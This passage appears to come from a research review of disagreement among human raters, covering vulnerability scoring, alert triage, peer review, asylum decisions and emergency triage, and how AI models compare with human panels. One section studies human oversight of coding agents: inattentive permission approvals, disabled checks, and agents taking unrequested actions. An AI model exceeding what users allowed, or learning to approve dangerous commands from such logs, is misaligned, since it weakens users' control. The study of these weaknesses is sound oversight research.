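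The two groups with security knowledge made fewer errors than the untrained students, but the professionals clearly beat the security students on only one field. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports the error rates. On whether a user must act, professionals were wrong 28% of the time and both groups of students 45%, perhaps because the professionals had seen more of how users behave. On whether the attack needs special conditions, professionals and security students were both wrong 35% of the time, and untrained students 47%. None of the participants had scored flaws with this version of CVSS before, which may have reduced the professionals' usual advantage.

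The 2020 paper shows how three randomly chosen participants, one from each group, scored a flaw in a Windows fax program. If Scope is unchanged, their answers give scores of 5.0, 7.3 and 8.4, compared with 7.8 from the expert group's answers. The untrained student got all seven fields wrong but was confident in the answers. The other two made one mistake each, on different fields. Each group's severity estimates were close to the experts' overall, but an average can hide large differences between individuals because overestimates cancel underestimates.

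The researchers left out Scope because even CVSS's designers disagree about it, so these error rates exclude the field on which Wunder's participants disagreed most consistently.

On five of the seven fields, error rates varied more from flaw to flaw than from person to person. This supports the view of Wunder and colleagues that the scale causes more of the errors than the people using it do. However, the analysis measures how error-prone each person is overall, so it would largely miss someone who misreads only one kind of flaw.

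In this experiment, "error" means disagreement with a panel. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, notes that CVSS has no ground truth and that its maintainers rely on expert opinion. An analyst who disagrees with the panel could have a better idea of which flaws attackers will use, but her score would still count as an error.

### Scores in public databases

Public databases contain far more scores than any experiment, but the scorers don't work independently. The US government's National Vulnerability Database rates many flaws that a software maker or another authority has also rated. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) found in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* that the two scores differed for 26,931 of 43,997 flaws, or 61%.

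The second scorer can often see the first score. The odds that the two scores differed were about eight times as high when the other authority published first as when the national database did. This could mean that other authorities tend to follow the database more than it follows them.

The scorers may also have different information or be rating different situations. A company that distributes Linux can reasonably give a flaw a lower score if its version has a protection switched on by default. *When "Critical" Loses Context*, a blog post by the security company JFrog, describes a flaw that the software's maintainers scored 4.8 because only an unusual setup exposes it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored it 9.8, which JFrog attributes to an assumption that every installation is exposed. Neither case shows that two people would disagree if they had the same information and were scoring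 the same setup.

Duplicate entries come closer to a fair test. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (2021) reports eight duplicates among flaws in Mozilla's software, and five of the eight had received different scores. Of two entries from the same bug report, one was rated medium and the other critical. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often scores differ.

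Zhang and colleagues also grouped flaws that had the same description, type of weakness and affected product. Microsoft had given different answers within 75 of its 159 groups, and Cisco within 4 of its 41. But software makers reuse standard wording for flaws that differ, so these counts don't measure how consistently each company judges the same flaw.

A model trained on these scores can learn the scorer's policy. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a published model that predicts CVSS answers from descriptions and tested it separately on each authority's scores. Its accuracy in predicting whether an attack requires a user to act fell by about 40% on flaws scored by the security company Wordfence. The researchers warn that such models may learn an organization's appetite for risk instead of severity.

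Measured disagreement between the databases has fallen recently. Before 2025, 48% of authorities typically differed from the national database on at least one field, compared with 16% afterwards. Fuller descriptions may be part of the reason. However, the calculation counts a flaw as agreement if the national database published no score of its own, so the percentage would also fall if the database scored fewer flaws.

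### Fewer categories and more explicit questions

*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) proposed replacing the CVSS score with a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An analyst answers a few questions, each answer determines the next question, and the last branch gives a priority for action. CISA has its own version for the US government.

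CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, ran a pilot to test whether analysts given the same information about a flaw reach the same answers. In the pilot, reported in *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, six analysts judged nine flaws, once as the supplier who would write the fix and once as the organization that would install it.

| Question | Options | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
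| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | 3 | 0.81 |
| Does an attacker gain partial or total control? | 2 | 0.68 |
| How exposed is the system? | 3 | 0.48 |
| How valuable is the supplier's portfolio? | 2 | 0.26 |
| How badly would it affect the organization's mission? | 5 | 0.15 |
| How badly would it affect safety? | 5 | 0.12 |
| Final priority, as the installing organization | 4 | 0.30 |
| Final priority, as the supplier | 4 | 0.23 |

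The analysts' agreement was low on the question about the supplier's portfolio (κ = 0.26), even though it had only two options. They agreed most when the information sheet more or less contained the answer, as it did for whether anyone was exploiting the flaw. For the questions about safety and mission, they had to imagine the consequences, and CERT/CC found that they started from very different background assumptions.

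Agreement on safety would probably be somewhat higher if near misses received partial credit, since no two analysts were more than two steps apart on the five-level scale. But the low agreement on final priorities matters more, because those priorities determine when the fix happens. In the installing role, some analysts' priorities were two steps apart on a scale with only four levels.

Even these κ values may be too high. Five of the six analysts had written the tree, and all six met to discuss their disagreements and could change their answers before anyone calculated κ. CERT/CC dropped the portfolio question and clarified several others but did not repeat the test. The analysts also didn't score the flaws with CVSS, so the pilot can't show which system produces more agreement.

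Explicit questions might work better if raters can't see what score their answers will produce. One of Wunder's participants admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, prevented this. Its eight raters answered 21 questions about each threat they judged, without calculating a score or choosing a severity band. Pairs of raters matched 92% of the time on the bands derived from their answers. That figure isn't corrected for chance, and the raters had practised on two examples first.

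Clearer rules about evidence may also help. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security measures on a four-level scale. They agreed on 60% of 30 ratings, with a κ of 0.58 under linear weights and 0.73 under quadratic weights. Many disagreements involved safeguards that were described in a document but not shown to be enforced. After discussion, the assessors gave ambiguous cases the lower rating. A rule like that should make future ratings more consistent, whether or not the lower rating is correct.

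Extra detail can mislead raters. *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS*, a 2018 experiment with 67 students, added information to the descriptions of flaws. One addition suggested that an attacker had to be logged in to an administrator's panel, when he only needed network access to it.

### Alerts and live incidents

None of these scoring exercises took place during an attack. Hospital researchers have had two nurses assess the same trauma patient within five minutes, but this is much harder to arrange in a security operations centre. A centre with too many alerts can seldom spare a second analyst to recheck one. If a second analyst looks half an hour later, the attacker may have moved on or a colleague may have disconnected the affected computer. Organizations also keep their incident records private, because they can expose weaknesses and customers'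 data.

Reusing old alerts in an experiment solves only part of the problem, because the raters may lack local knowledge. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes fieldwork in which researchers worked in a centre and triaged alerts themselves. Analysts there gathered evidence from several systems but also relied on what they knew about the organisation. An analyst might know, for example, that an odd-looking login belongs to a contractor who always works at night. Outsiders without that knowledge could disagree about the same alert in ways that colleagues wouldn't.

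Some published comparisons provide no evidence of how often analysts agree with each other. *SIR-Bench* (2026) compares an AI agent's results with a typical range for experienced analysts, who are said to catch 85–90% of real attacks. That range comes from general operational data, not from analysts working on the same cases. Two analysts who each catch 85% of attacks could agree on anything from 70% to 100% of them, depending on how many of the same attacks they miss. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment with 40 participants but leaves it for future work.

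Studies should report results for real attacks separately, because agreement on them can differ sharply from agreement on harmless alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five AI methods on both kinds of alert. All five dismissed 879 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, so they were unanimous on 86% of them. Of the 225 alerts from real attacks, all five caught 32 and all five missed 26, so they were unanimous on 26%. Human analysts may behave quite differently.

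Studies of agreement also need to separate judgments made during an incident from judgments made afterwards. An engineer might call an outage minor at 3 a.m., and a reviewer might call it major a week later after learning that customers lost data. Both may have judged well from what they knew, so this isn't rater disagreement in the usual sense. The same distinction applies when investigators classify the causes of an accident or a patient-safety incident. Comparing two investigators who read the same file can test whether the classification scheme is reliable, but their agreement doesn't show that they would have made the same decision during the incident. A fairer test of live judgment would show several people only the information available at one moment, as the Venice study did with recorded emergency calls.

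Developers train systems on analysts' past decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one that imitates analysts' actions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones. If only one analyst handled each alert, these records contain no second opinion. *REFINE* (2026) points out that triage criteria change over time, so a model trained on last year's decisions may apply rules that the centre has since dropped.

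## Noise audits and random assignment in approval decisions

The person who approves a loan, an asylum claim or an AI agent's command usually decides alone, so approval records rarely contain a second opinion. Researchers can still measure disagreement in two ways. In a noise audit, several professionals decide the same file independently. In a random-assignment study, each file goes to one person chosen at random. With enough files, everyone gets a similar mix, so if one official approves 60% and another 30%, they probably have different thresholds.

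Audits are somewhat artificial. Participants often know that nobody will be paid or refused, and the few files they judge may not resemble the rest of the work. Unless participants judge the same file twice, an audit also can't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise.

Random-assignment studies use real decisions, but they show only what share of files each person approves, not whether two people would approve the same ones. If two people would approve shares *a* and *b* of the same files, the share they disagree on is at least |*a* − *b*| and at most the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*. For example, two officials who each approve 40% could agree on every file or disagree on as many as 80% of them.

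### The insurance audit

The best-known noise audit took place at a large insurance company. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman says the company created realistic, routine cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and about 50 underwriters priced them. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem* puts the number of underwriters at 48 and dates the audit to 2015.

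The measure was the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by their average. For example, quotes of $7,250 and $12,750 differ by $5,500 and average $10,000, which gives 55%. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports a median of 55% for the company's underwriters and 43% for its claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out.

Kahneman recalls in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives* that the company's executives had expected judgments to vary by about 10%. When he and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much expert judgments vary, the median answer was also 10%.

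The underwriters set prices instead of approving or refusing cover, but a high price can have the same effect as a refusal. A customer willing to pay at most $10,000 would get cover from the first underwriter in the example but not from the second.

Kahneman and his co-authors have not published the company's name or the individual prices, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference was level noise and how much was pattern noise.

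NBC New York summarises the book's noise audit protocol, in which at least 12 people judge two or three realistic cases without talking to each other. The executives who assemble the cases say beforehand how much disagreement they expect and how much they would accept. Two or three cases may be enough to reveal a problem, but they are too few to estimate any one person's approval threshold.

### Two committees for the same papers

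NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice audited its own approval decisions. In 2014, program chairs Cortes and Lawrence had two independent committees review about 10% of submissions (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version, run in 2021, in which the reviewers didn't know that a paper had a second committee.

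| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by the first and second committees | 43 and 44 | 206 and 195 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance (from the counts above) | 39% | 35% |
| κ (from the counts above) | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees still agreed on most papers because both rejected most of them. A model that rejected everything would have matched a 2021 committee 77% of the time, as often as the other committee did.

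The 2021 figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without these papers, disagreement rises to 27% and κ falls to 0.31. But authors were more likely to withdraw after bad reviews, so both committees would probably have rejected most of the 118.

Some authors may have increased the disagreement by putting more effort into answering the friendlier committee. In 50 cases, they replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores. The conference accepted just two of those papers, so these cases can explain very few of the 203 disagreements.

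Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the people who had overseen the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper was borderline. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. The responses covered only 99 of the 203 papers.

Agreement was even lower for rarer decisions. The committees flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethics review, a form of escalation, but only three papers were flagged by both. They still agreed on about 96% of all papers, because neither committee flagged most of them, but κ was only 0.11.

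The experiment also shows that committees can have similar acceptance rates while disagreeing about which papers to accept. The two sets of committees accepted 23.4% and 22.1% of the papers, so a study that compared only these rates would have found almost identical thresholds. The committees could have disagreed about anywhere from 1% to 45% of the papers and still produced these rates.

Cortes and Lawrence modeled each 2014 score as the sum of the paper's quality as reviewers in general saw it, the reviewer's overall generosity, and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so generosity accounted for about 9% of the total and particular opinions for 46%. Randomly assigning papers to reviewers would reveal the differences in generosity but not the differences of opinion about particular papers.

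Cortes and Lawrence also compared review scores with later citations. They found no detectable correlation among accepted papers, but they did find one among rejected papers. This suggests that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones, although citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

### Asylum judges in one court

TRAC, a nonprofit that analyses US government records, publishes the share of asylum cases that each immigration judge grants. In the San Francisco court, one judge granted 97.1% and another 4.8% over about six years to August 2025. If their cases were similar, the two judges would disagree about at least 92% of them. This was the widest gap within any US immigration court, so it is weak evidence of how much typical colleagues differ.

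According to a TRAC report on one judge, reproduced by MyAttorneyUSA (2025), judges should have similar mixes of cases if their court assigns cases at random and each judge has enough of them. Differences in their decisions should then partly reflect their judicial philosophies. Comparisons between judges are much weaker if the judges specialise in certain cases or hearing locations. For example, the report gives a 77% denial rate for applicants without lawyers, so a judge who sees many of them will probably deny more claims.

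A judge's grant rate also depends on when the judge heard cases. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges nationally granted more than half of claims earlier in President Biden's term but only 5.5% in June 2026. A judge who heard mostly earlier cases could therefore look much more lenient than a colleague who heard mostly later ones, even if both applied the same standard. These problems may explain part of the gap in San Francisco, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

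Individual judges' denial rates have changed too. Of 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points. Policies and the mix of cases also changed over that period, so the judges' own thresholds may have moved less. Whatever the cause, a model trained on a judge's 2021 decisions could poorly predict the same judge's decisions in 2026.

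### Approving software changes

Programmers and AI agents propose changes to shared software through pull requests, which another person usually reviews. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 pull requests from agents with 953 from humans in the same projects. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the humans'.

In one project, reviewers approved 31 of 283 requests from agents and 205 of 284 from humans. Differences in the code could explain this gap, but the same deletion of code went through under a human author's name and stalled at approval under a bot's account. This suggests that approval can depend on who is asking, though one deletion is very little evidence.

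A missing approval isn't always a refusal. Of the human requests that nobody else had approved, 61% were merged into the software anyway, usually by the author.

Reviewers' habits can also shift. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

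Yu and colleagues think that reviewers were probably checking less carefully. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the study. Approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, which counts against the updates as an explanation. But experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give to agents.

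Of the 400 reviewers, 52 never approved anything and five always did. These extremes don't show how much their approval thresholds differed, because reviewers didn't receive pull requests at random. Some reviewers may also only comment and leave the decision to someone else.

### How much users differ about agents' actions

AI agents that write code or handle email often ask permission before they act. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) effectively ran a noise audit of these approvals. People from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

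In one group, 34 people had to approve or deny every action. Of these people, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Between 32% and 35% approved each of the other five unrequested actions, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance.

Based on these counts, two randomly chosen participants would agree on 59% of the unrequested actions, with a κ of 0.14. If the airport call is excluded, κ is about zero. A model that always gave the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen participant 71% of the time. The participants had no real money or messages at stake. They saw each action only once, so we don't know how stable their answers were.

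How much people disagree about access to personal data depends heavily on the type of data. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 205 people what a future assistant could share with various apps. The published spread of answers implies a nearly even split on account credentials but about 98% agreement on music listening history. The paper emphasises how similar the participants were, while *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes the same data as highly varied.

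Some differences between users seem to be stable. A model predicted users' lasting choices (always share or never share) with 66.9% accuracy without their earlier decisions and 85.1% with them. Sharing everything would have been right 69% of the time. The test excluded one-time choices, which may have been harder to predict.

Software developers also differ in how much freedom they give agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers to rate that freedom on a five-point scale for 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Some of the 27.6% may come from differences in the developers' projects or in how they used the scale. The remaining 70.3% includes random error and individual developers' views about particular activities.

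### Why a high approval rate is weak evidence of agreement

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. If two users each approve 97% of the same set of requests, they can disagree about at most 6% of them. But they could disagree about every request that either refuses, and those are the requests for which approval matters most.

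Many approvals may be correct judgments about routine commands, but others reflect inattention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Anthropic replaced one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible reason, but it may also be that people who click quickly get through more prompts.

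Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, the result shows that inattention can look like agreement. If all the testers had seen the same command, two of them would have given the same answer 77% of the time, mostly because both had missed the danger.

Some users also skip approval prompts for convenience, which affects the log. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. The log then contains no human decisions on the actions that follow, and the remaining prompts are no longer a fair sample of what the agent does.

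Fewer manual approvals don't necessarily mean less supervision. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic analysis reposted by The Greek Courier, found that experienced users more often let Claude Code run without manual approval. But they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some may have preferred to work this way from the start and only later changed the default settings.

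The way a system asks for approval can also change people's decisions. Another group in Yan's experiment first set rules for four kinds of action, and chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about unrequested actions, this group approved 67%, compared with 40% in the group that had to decide on every action. People who had chosen "never" saw fewer requests, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because 60% of unrequested actions still went ahead when those the rules allowed or blocked automatically are included. The comparison is not fully random, however, because Yan assigned some later participants only to the group that set rules.

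Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. An agent trained only on the permission log would have few examples of users objecting. It could learn to approve nearly everything, including dangerous commands its operator would have refused after reading them properly.

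## Studies that compare AI with several people on the same cases

A fair comparison requires the model and at least two people to judge the same cases from the same information, with the same measure of agreement for every pair. Suppose an AI model and a triage nurse give the same answer on 80% of patients. If a second nurse agrees with the first on 78% of the same patients, the model is about as close to the first nurse as a colleague is, but if the two nurses agree on 95%, the model is a poor substitute. The nurses' rate of agreement can't be taken from another study, because agreement depends on the mix of cases, the number of categories and how disagreements are weighted.

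Few triage studies of language models (systems such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text) meet this standard.

### One model and two nurses

Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, asked two experienced emergency nurses and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to assign ESI levels to the same 50 simulated cases. Each case combined data from a real emergency visit with an invented Arabic conversation between a nurse and a Hajj pilgrim. The reference label was the level a nurse had assigned at the original visit.

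| Pair | Weighted κ |
|---|---|
| Nurse 1 and nurse 2 | 0.842 |
| GPT-5.2 and nurse 1 | 0.850 |
| GPT-5.2 and nurse 2 | 0.866 |
| Nurse 1 and the reference label | 0.833 |
| Nurse 2 and the reference label | 0.838 |
| GPT-5.2 and the reference label | 0.902 |

GPT-5.2 agreed with each nurse slightly more than the nurses agreed with each other. But with 50 cases, a κ of 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.91, so differences of 0.008 and 0.024 could easily be due to chance.

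The values are also high partly because of the weighting and the choice of cases. GPT-5.2 matched the reference level on only 72% of the 50 cases, so its κ of 0.902 is possible only with weights that give a lot of credit for near misses, such as quadratic ones. The researchers drew the 50 cases from a set of 1,000 with equal numbers at all five levels, whereas about 86% of the hospital's patients were at level 2 or 3, and a wider spread of severity raises κ.

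The conversations are a more serious problem. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, wrote them from instructions that included the correct triage level. The instructions prohibited revealing the level but described how patients at each level behave. For example, a level 1 patient might be unconscious, while a level 5 patient mainly wants reassurance. Conversations at levels 1 and 2 also had to be shorter. A reader could therefore guess a good deal about the level from tone and length.

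The results suggest that the conversations gave away the answer. Over all 1,000 cases, GPT-5.2 gave the reference level 41.8% of the time from the hospital data alone and 71.1% of the time with the conversation added. At level 1, its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 93.0%. Yet when Albalawi and colleagues checked 50 conversations against the records, they found no new clinical facts, only repeated or rephrased ones. They think the rephrasing provided useful context, but conversations that gave away the answer could also produce a large gain without new facts.

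The nurses read the same conversations, so any hints probably raised all six κ values. The comparison between the model and the nurses is therefore more trustworthy than the values themselves, but it may still favour GPT-5.2 if GPT-5.2 is better than a nurse at picking up hints in text written by a related model.

### What a physician's label can prove

In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026) compared nurses and two models with physicians on 1,505 children at a hospital in Istanbul. A nurse assigned each child a triage level, and a paediatric specialist who hadn't seen that level reassessed the child within 15 to 30 minutes of arrival. The models received a short written summary later the same day. The study treats the specialist's level as correct. No child was at level 1, so "critical" means level 2.

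| | Same level as the physician | κ with the physician | Rated more urgent than the physician did | Critical children missed, out of 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 53.1% | 0.42 | 12.4% | 81 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 76.1% | 0.69 | 9.1% | 22 |
| Grok 3 | 47.0% | 0.31 | 36.3% | 3 |

ChatGPT's answers were clearly closer to the physicians' than the nurses' were. That would make ChatGPT better at triage than the nurses if the physicians were right, but the study didn't measure how closely two physicians would agree about the same child. If two physicians would agree at a κ of about 0.45, the nurses matched the physicians nearly as well as a second physician would have. If they would agree at 0.85, both the nurses and ChatGPT fell well short of a second physician.

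Part of the nurses' disagreement with the physicians seems to come from different thresholds. The nurses rated 34.5% of the children as less urgent than the physicians did, and only 12.4% as more urgent. The physicians also worked under less time pressure and could use the results of a limited physical examination. Some children may have improved or worsened between the two assessments.

Grok 3 agreed least with the physicians but missed the fewest critical children, because it called about 340 children critical. The κ values therefore don't identify the safest rater. Aygun and colleagues also recorded whether each child went home or was admitted. Admission would be a more independent check than another clinician's triage level, although it also depends on a doctor's decision.

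### A large study without a second physician

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the triage notes of 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. They compared the models' answers with the triage levels that 25 physicians had assigned in real time. One physician assigned each patient's level, though the physicians could consult a senior colleague when unsure.

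The best model, DeepSeek, reached a quadratically weighted κ of 0.467 (95% interval 0.457 to 0.476). The large sample makes this estimate precise, but we can't judge from that precision whether 0.467 is good. The paper's abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4 about the same κ, but its results table lists 0.402.

Nedos and colleagues conclude that no model reached strong agreement, which they define as a κ above 0.80, but a second physician might not have reached it either. Quadratically weighted κ behaves much like a correlation, so the square-root limit for continuous scores gives a rough guide. By that guide, no model could reach 0.80 unless two physicians would agree at 0.64 or more. If two physicians would agree at 0.50, a perfect model could reach about 0.71 against one of them, and DeepSeek did almost as well as a second physician would. If they would agree at 0.80, the limit is about 0.89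 and DeepSeek did badly.

Agreement between clinicians using triage scales elsewhere has often been around 0.75, but those studies used other patients and measured agreement with different statistics. A better comparison would include two more opinions on a sample of the Greek patients, one from a physician at the bedside and one from a physician who reads only the notes. The bedside physician's opinion would show how much physicians disagree, and the other opinion would show how much the notes leave out.

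A single κ also doesn't show other differences between the models. Gemini 2.5 had almost the same κ as DeepSeek (0.465) but gave exactly the physician's level for only 43.6% of patients, compared with 59.4% for DeepSeek. On average, each of the seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, by 0.15 to 0.74 levels. Adjusting a model's threshold might remove some of that disagreement without improving how it ranks patients.

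### A human baseline on different terms

In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) checked their reference labels, but only on a small sample. They gave several models 1,057 recorded triage conversations from three South Korean hospitals. The models had to separate urgent patients (level 3) from less urgent ones (levels 4 and 5), with the triage nurse's level as the reference label. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the nurses most often, on 73.8% of patients.

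Two emergency physicians also reviewed 50 of the cases, and a third settled their disagreements. Their consensus matched the nurse's level on 46 cases (92%, κ = 0.793).

The 92% comes from 50 cases, three levels and a panel's consensus, while the 73.8% comes from 1,057 cases, two categories and a single model. The 18-point difference therefore doesn't reliably show how far the model fell short of a physician. The comparison would have been much fairer if Lee and colleagues had scored the models on the same 50 cases, against each physician separately.

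The 73.8% is also only 1.8 percentage points higher than a model would have scored by always answering "urgent", because the nurses had put 72.0% of the patients at level 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was also 72.0%. The published error rates imply a κ of about 0.47 for Flash and 0.17 for Pro, compared with zero for always answering "urgent".

### Models' agreement with themselves

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Neither Albalawi and colleagues nor Aygun and colleagues could measure this variation, because they ran each model only once per case.

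*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 50 written cases in Chinese. Each model received each case in three separate conversations in August 2026. Two urologists classified every reply as advising immediate emergency care, a routine appointment or observation at home. The share of cases on which a model gave the same advice all three times ranged from 78% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 96% for Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant. For ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 94%.

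Human self-agreement is usually measured with two answers per case, and three answers are less likely to all match, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the human figures. Two runs of Claude would agree on between 78% and 85% of the cases, depending on whether the inconsistent cases split two to one or three ways. The inconsistency affected some emergencies. For three of the 25, Claude advised something other than immediate emergency care in at least one run.

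A model can give the same wrong answer every time. Ant Afu's advice matched the reference label in at most 137 of its 150 replies (91.3%), so at least 13 replies were wrong. Its two inconsistent cases can account for at most six of these errors, so it must have given the same wrong advice three times on at least three other cases.

The two urologists in the study had a κ of 0.991, which measures how well they agreed on what advice a model's reply contained. It isn't a human baseline for the models' accuracy of 89%, because it doesn't measure how well the urologists agreed on the urgency of the cases.

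### The alternative annotator test

Even with a proper human baseline, someone has to decide how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this decision. At least three people label the same cases, preferably 50 to 100 of them. With nurses A, B and C, the test works like this:

1. Set nurse A aside. For each patient, find the share of the other nurses who gave the same answer as A, and the share who gave the same answer as the model.
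2. Give A a point if her share is at least as high as the model's. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as hers. If they tie, both get a point.
3. Average the points over all patients. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's average is significantly higher than A's average minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat the process for B and C, and correct the results for having run several tests.
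5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the nurses.

The allowance, ε, is made because a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest setting it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

These allowances are large enough to change the result. Suppose that over 100 patients the model and nurse A tie on 64, A does better on 22 and the model on 14. With ties counted for both, A's average is 0.86 and the model's is 0.78. With an ε of 0.2, the model still beats A under the test (p ≈ 0.024). If the results for B and C are similar, the model passes, although each nurse was closer to her colleagues than the model was. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given its lower cost. Calderon and colleagues say ε should also reflect the harm mistakes could do, which would justify a much smaller value for decisions about escalation.

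The study applied the test to ten datasets, using models from 2024 and earlier, such as GPT-4o. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. Performance also varied within tasks. When judging images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The test can go wrong when one answer is very common. People rating the factual consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral passed on this question, and it was the only model whose scores were similarly lopsided. The others gave the top score only about 30% of the time. Similarly, a model that never escalated anyone could pass if escalations were rare and the nurses disagreed about which patients needed them. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare answers more weight when one answer dominates.

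### Swapping a model into a panel

Another approach is to test whether a panel's overall agreement changes when a model takes one person's place. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced each member of a panel in turn with GPT-4o mini and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha each time. They then tested whether the average change in either direction was too small to matter, setting the limit at a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

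The model passed the test on film ratings, where alpha was 0.199 both with and without it. It failed on judgments of whether political statements were true, where alpha was 0.098 for people alone and 0.100 with the model. He and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of fact-checking. Their figures barely support this explanation, because the model hardly changed the panel's agreement. The estimates may have been too uncertain to establish equivalence.

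The panels were also so large that replacing one person could have little effect on agreement. The fact-checking panel had 43 members, and even replacing one member's answers with random ones lowered alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090.

A two-sided test can also reject a model for raising the panel's agreement. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks only whether the model lowers agreement too much. The test also works when different people have labelled different cases, which suits a team working in shifts. It repeatedly draws a random sample of cases and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's answer. The model passes if alpha falls by no more than the permitted amount in at least 95% of the samples.

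The test permits a loss of 10% of the human disagreement, so agreement can fall from 0.90 to 0.89 or from 0.20 to 0.12. Because the permitted loss grows as human agreement falls, random answers can pass once human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. By that standard, the film ratings in the study by He and colleagues were borderline and the fact-checking data were unsuitable.

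Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Using each model's best prompt raised this to 47%, but trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Results varied greatly by task. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed at 0.90.

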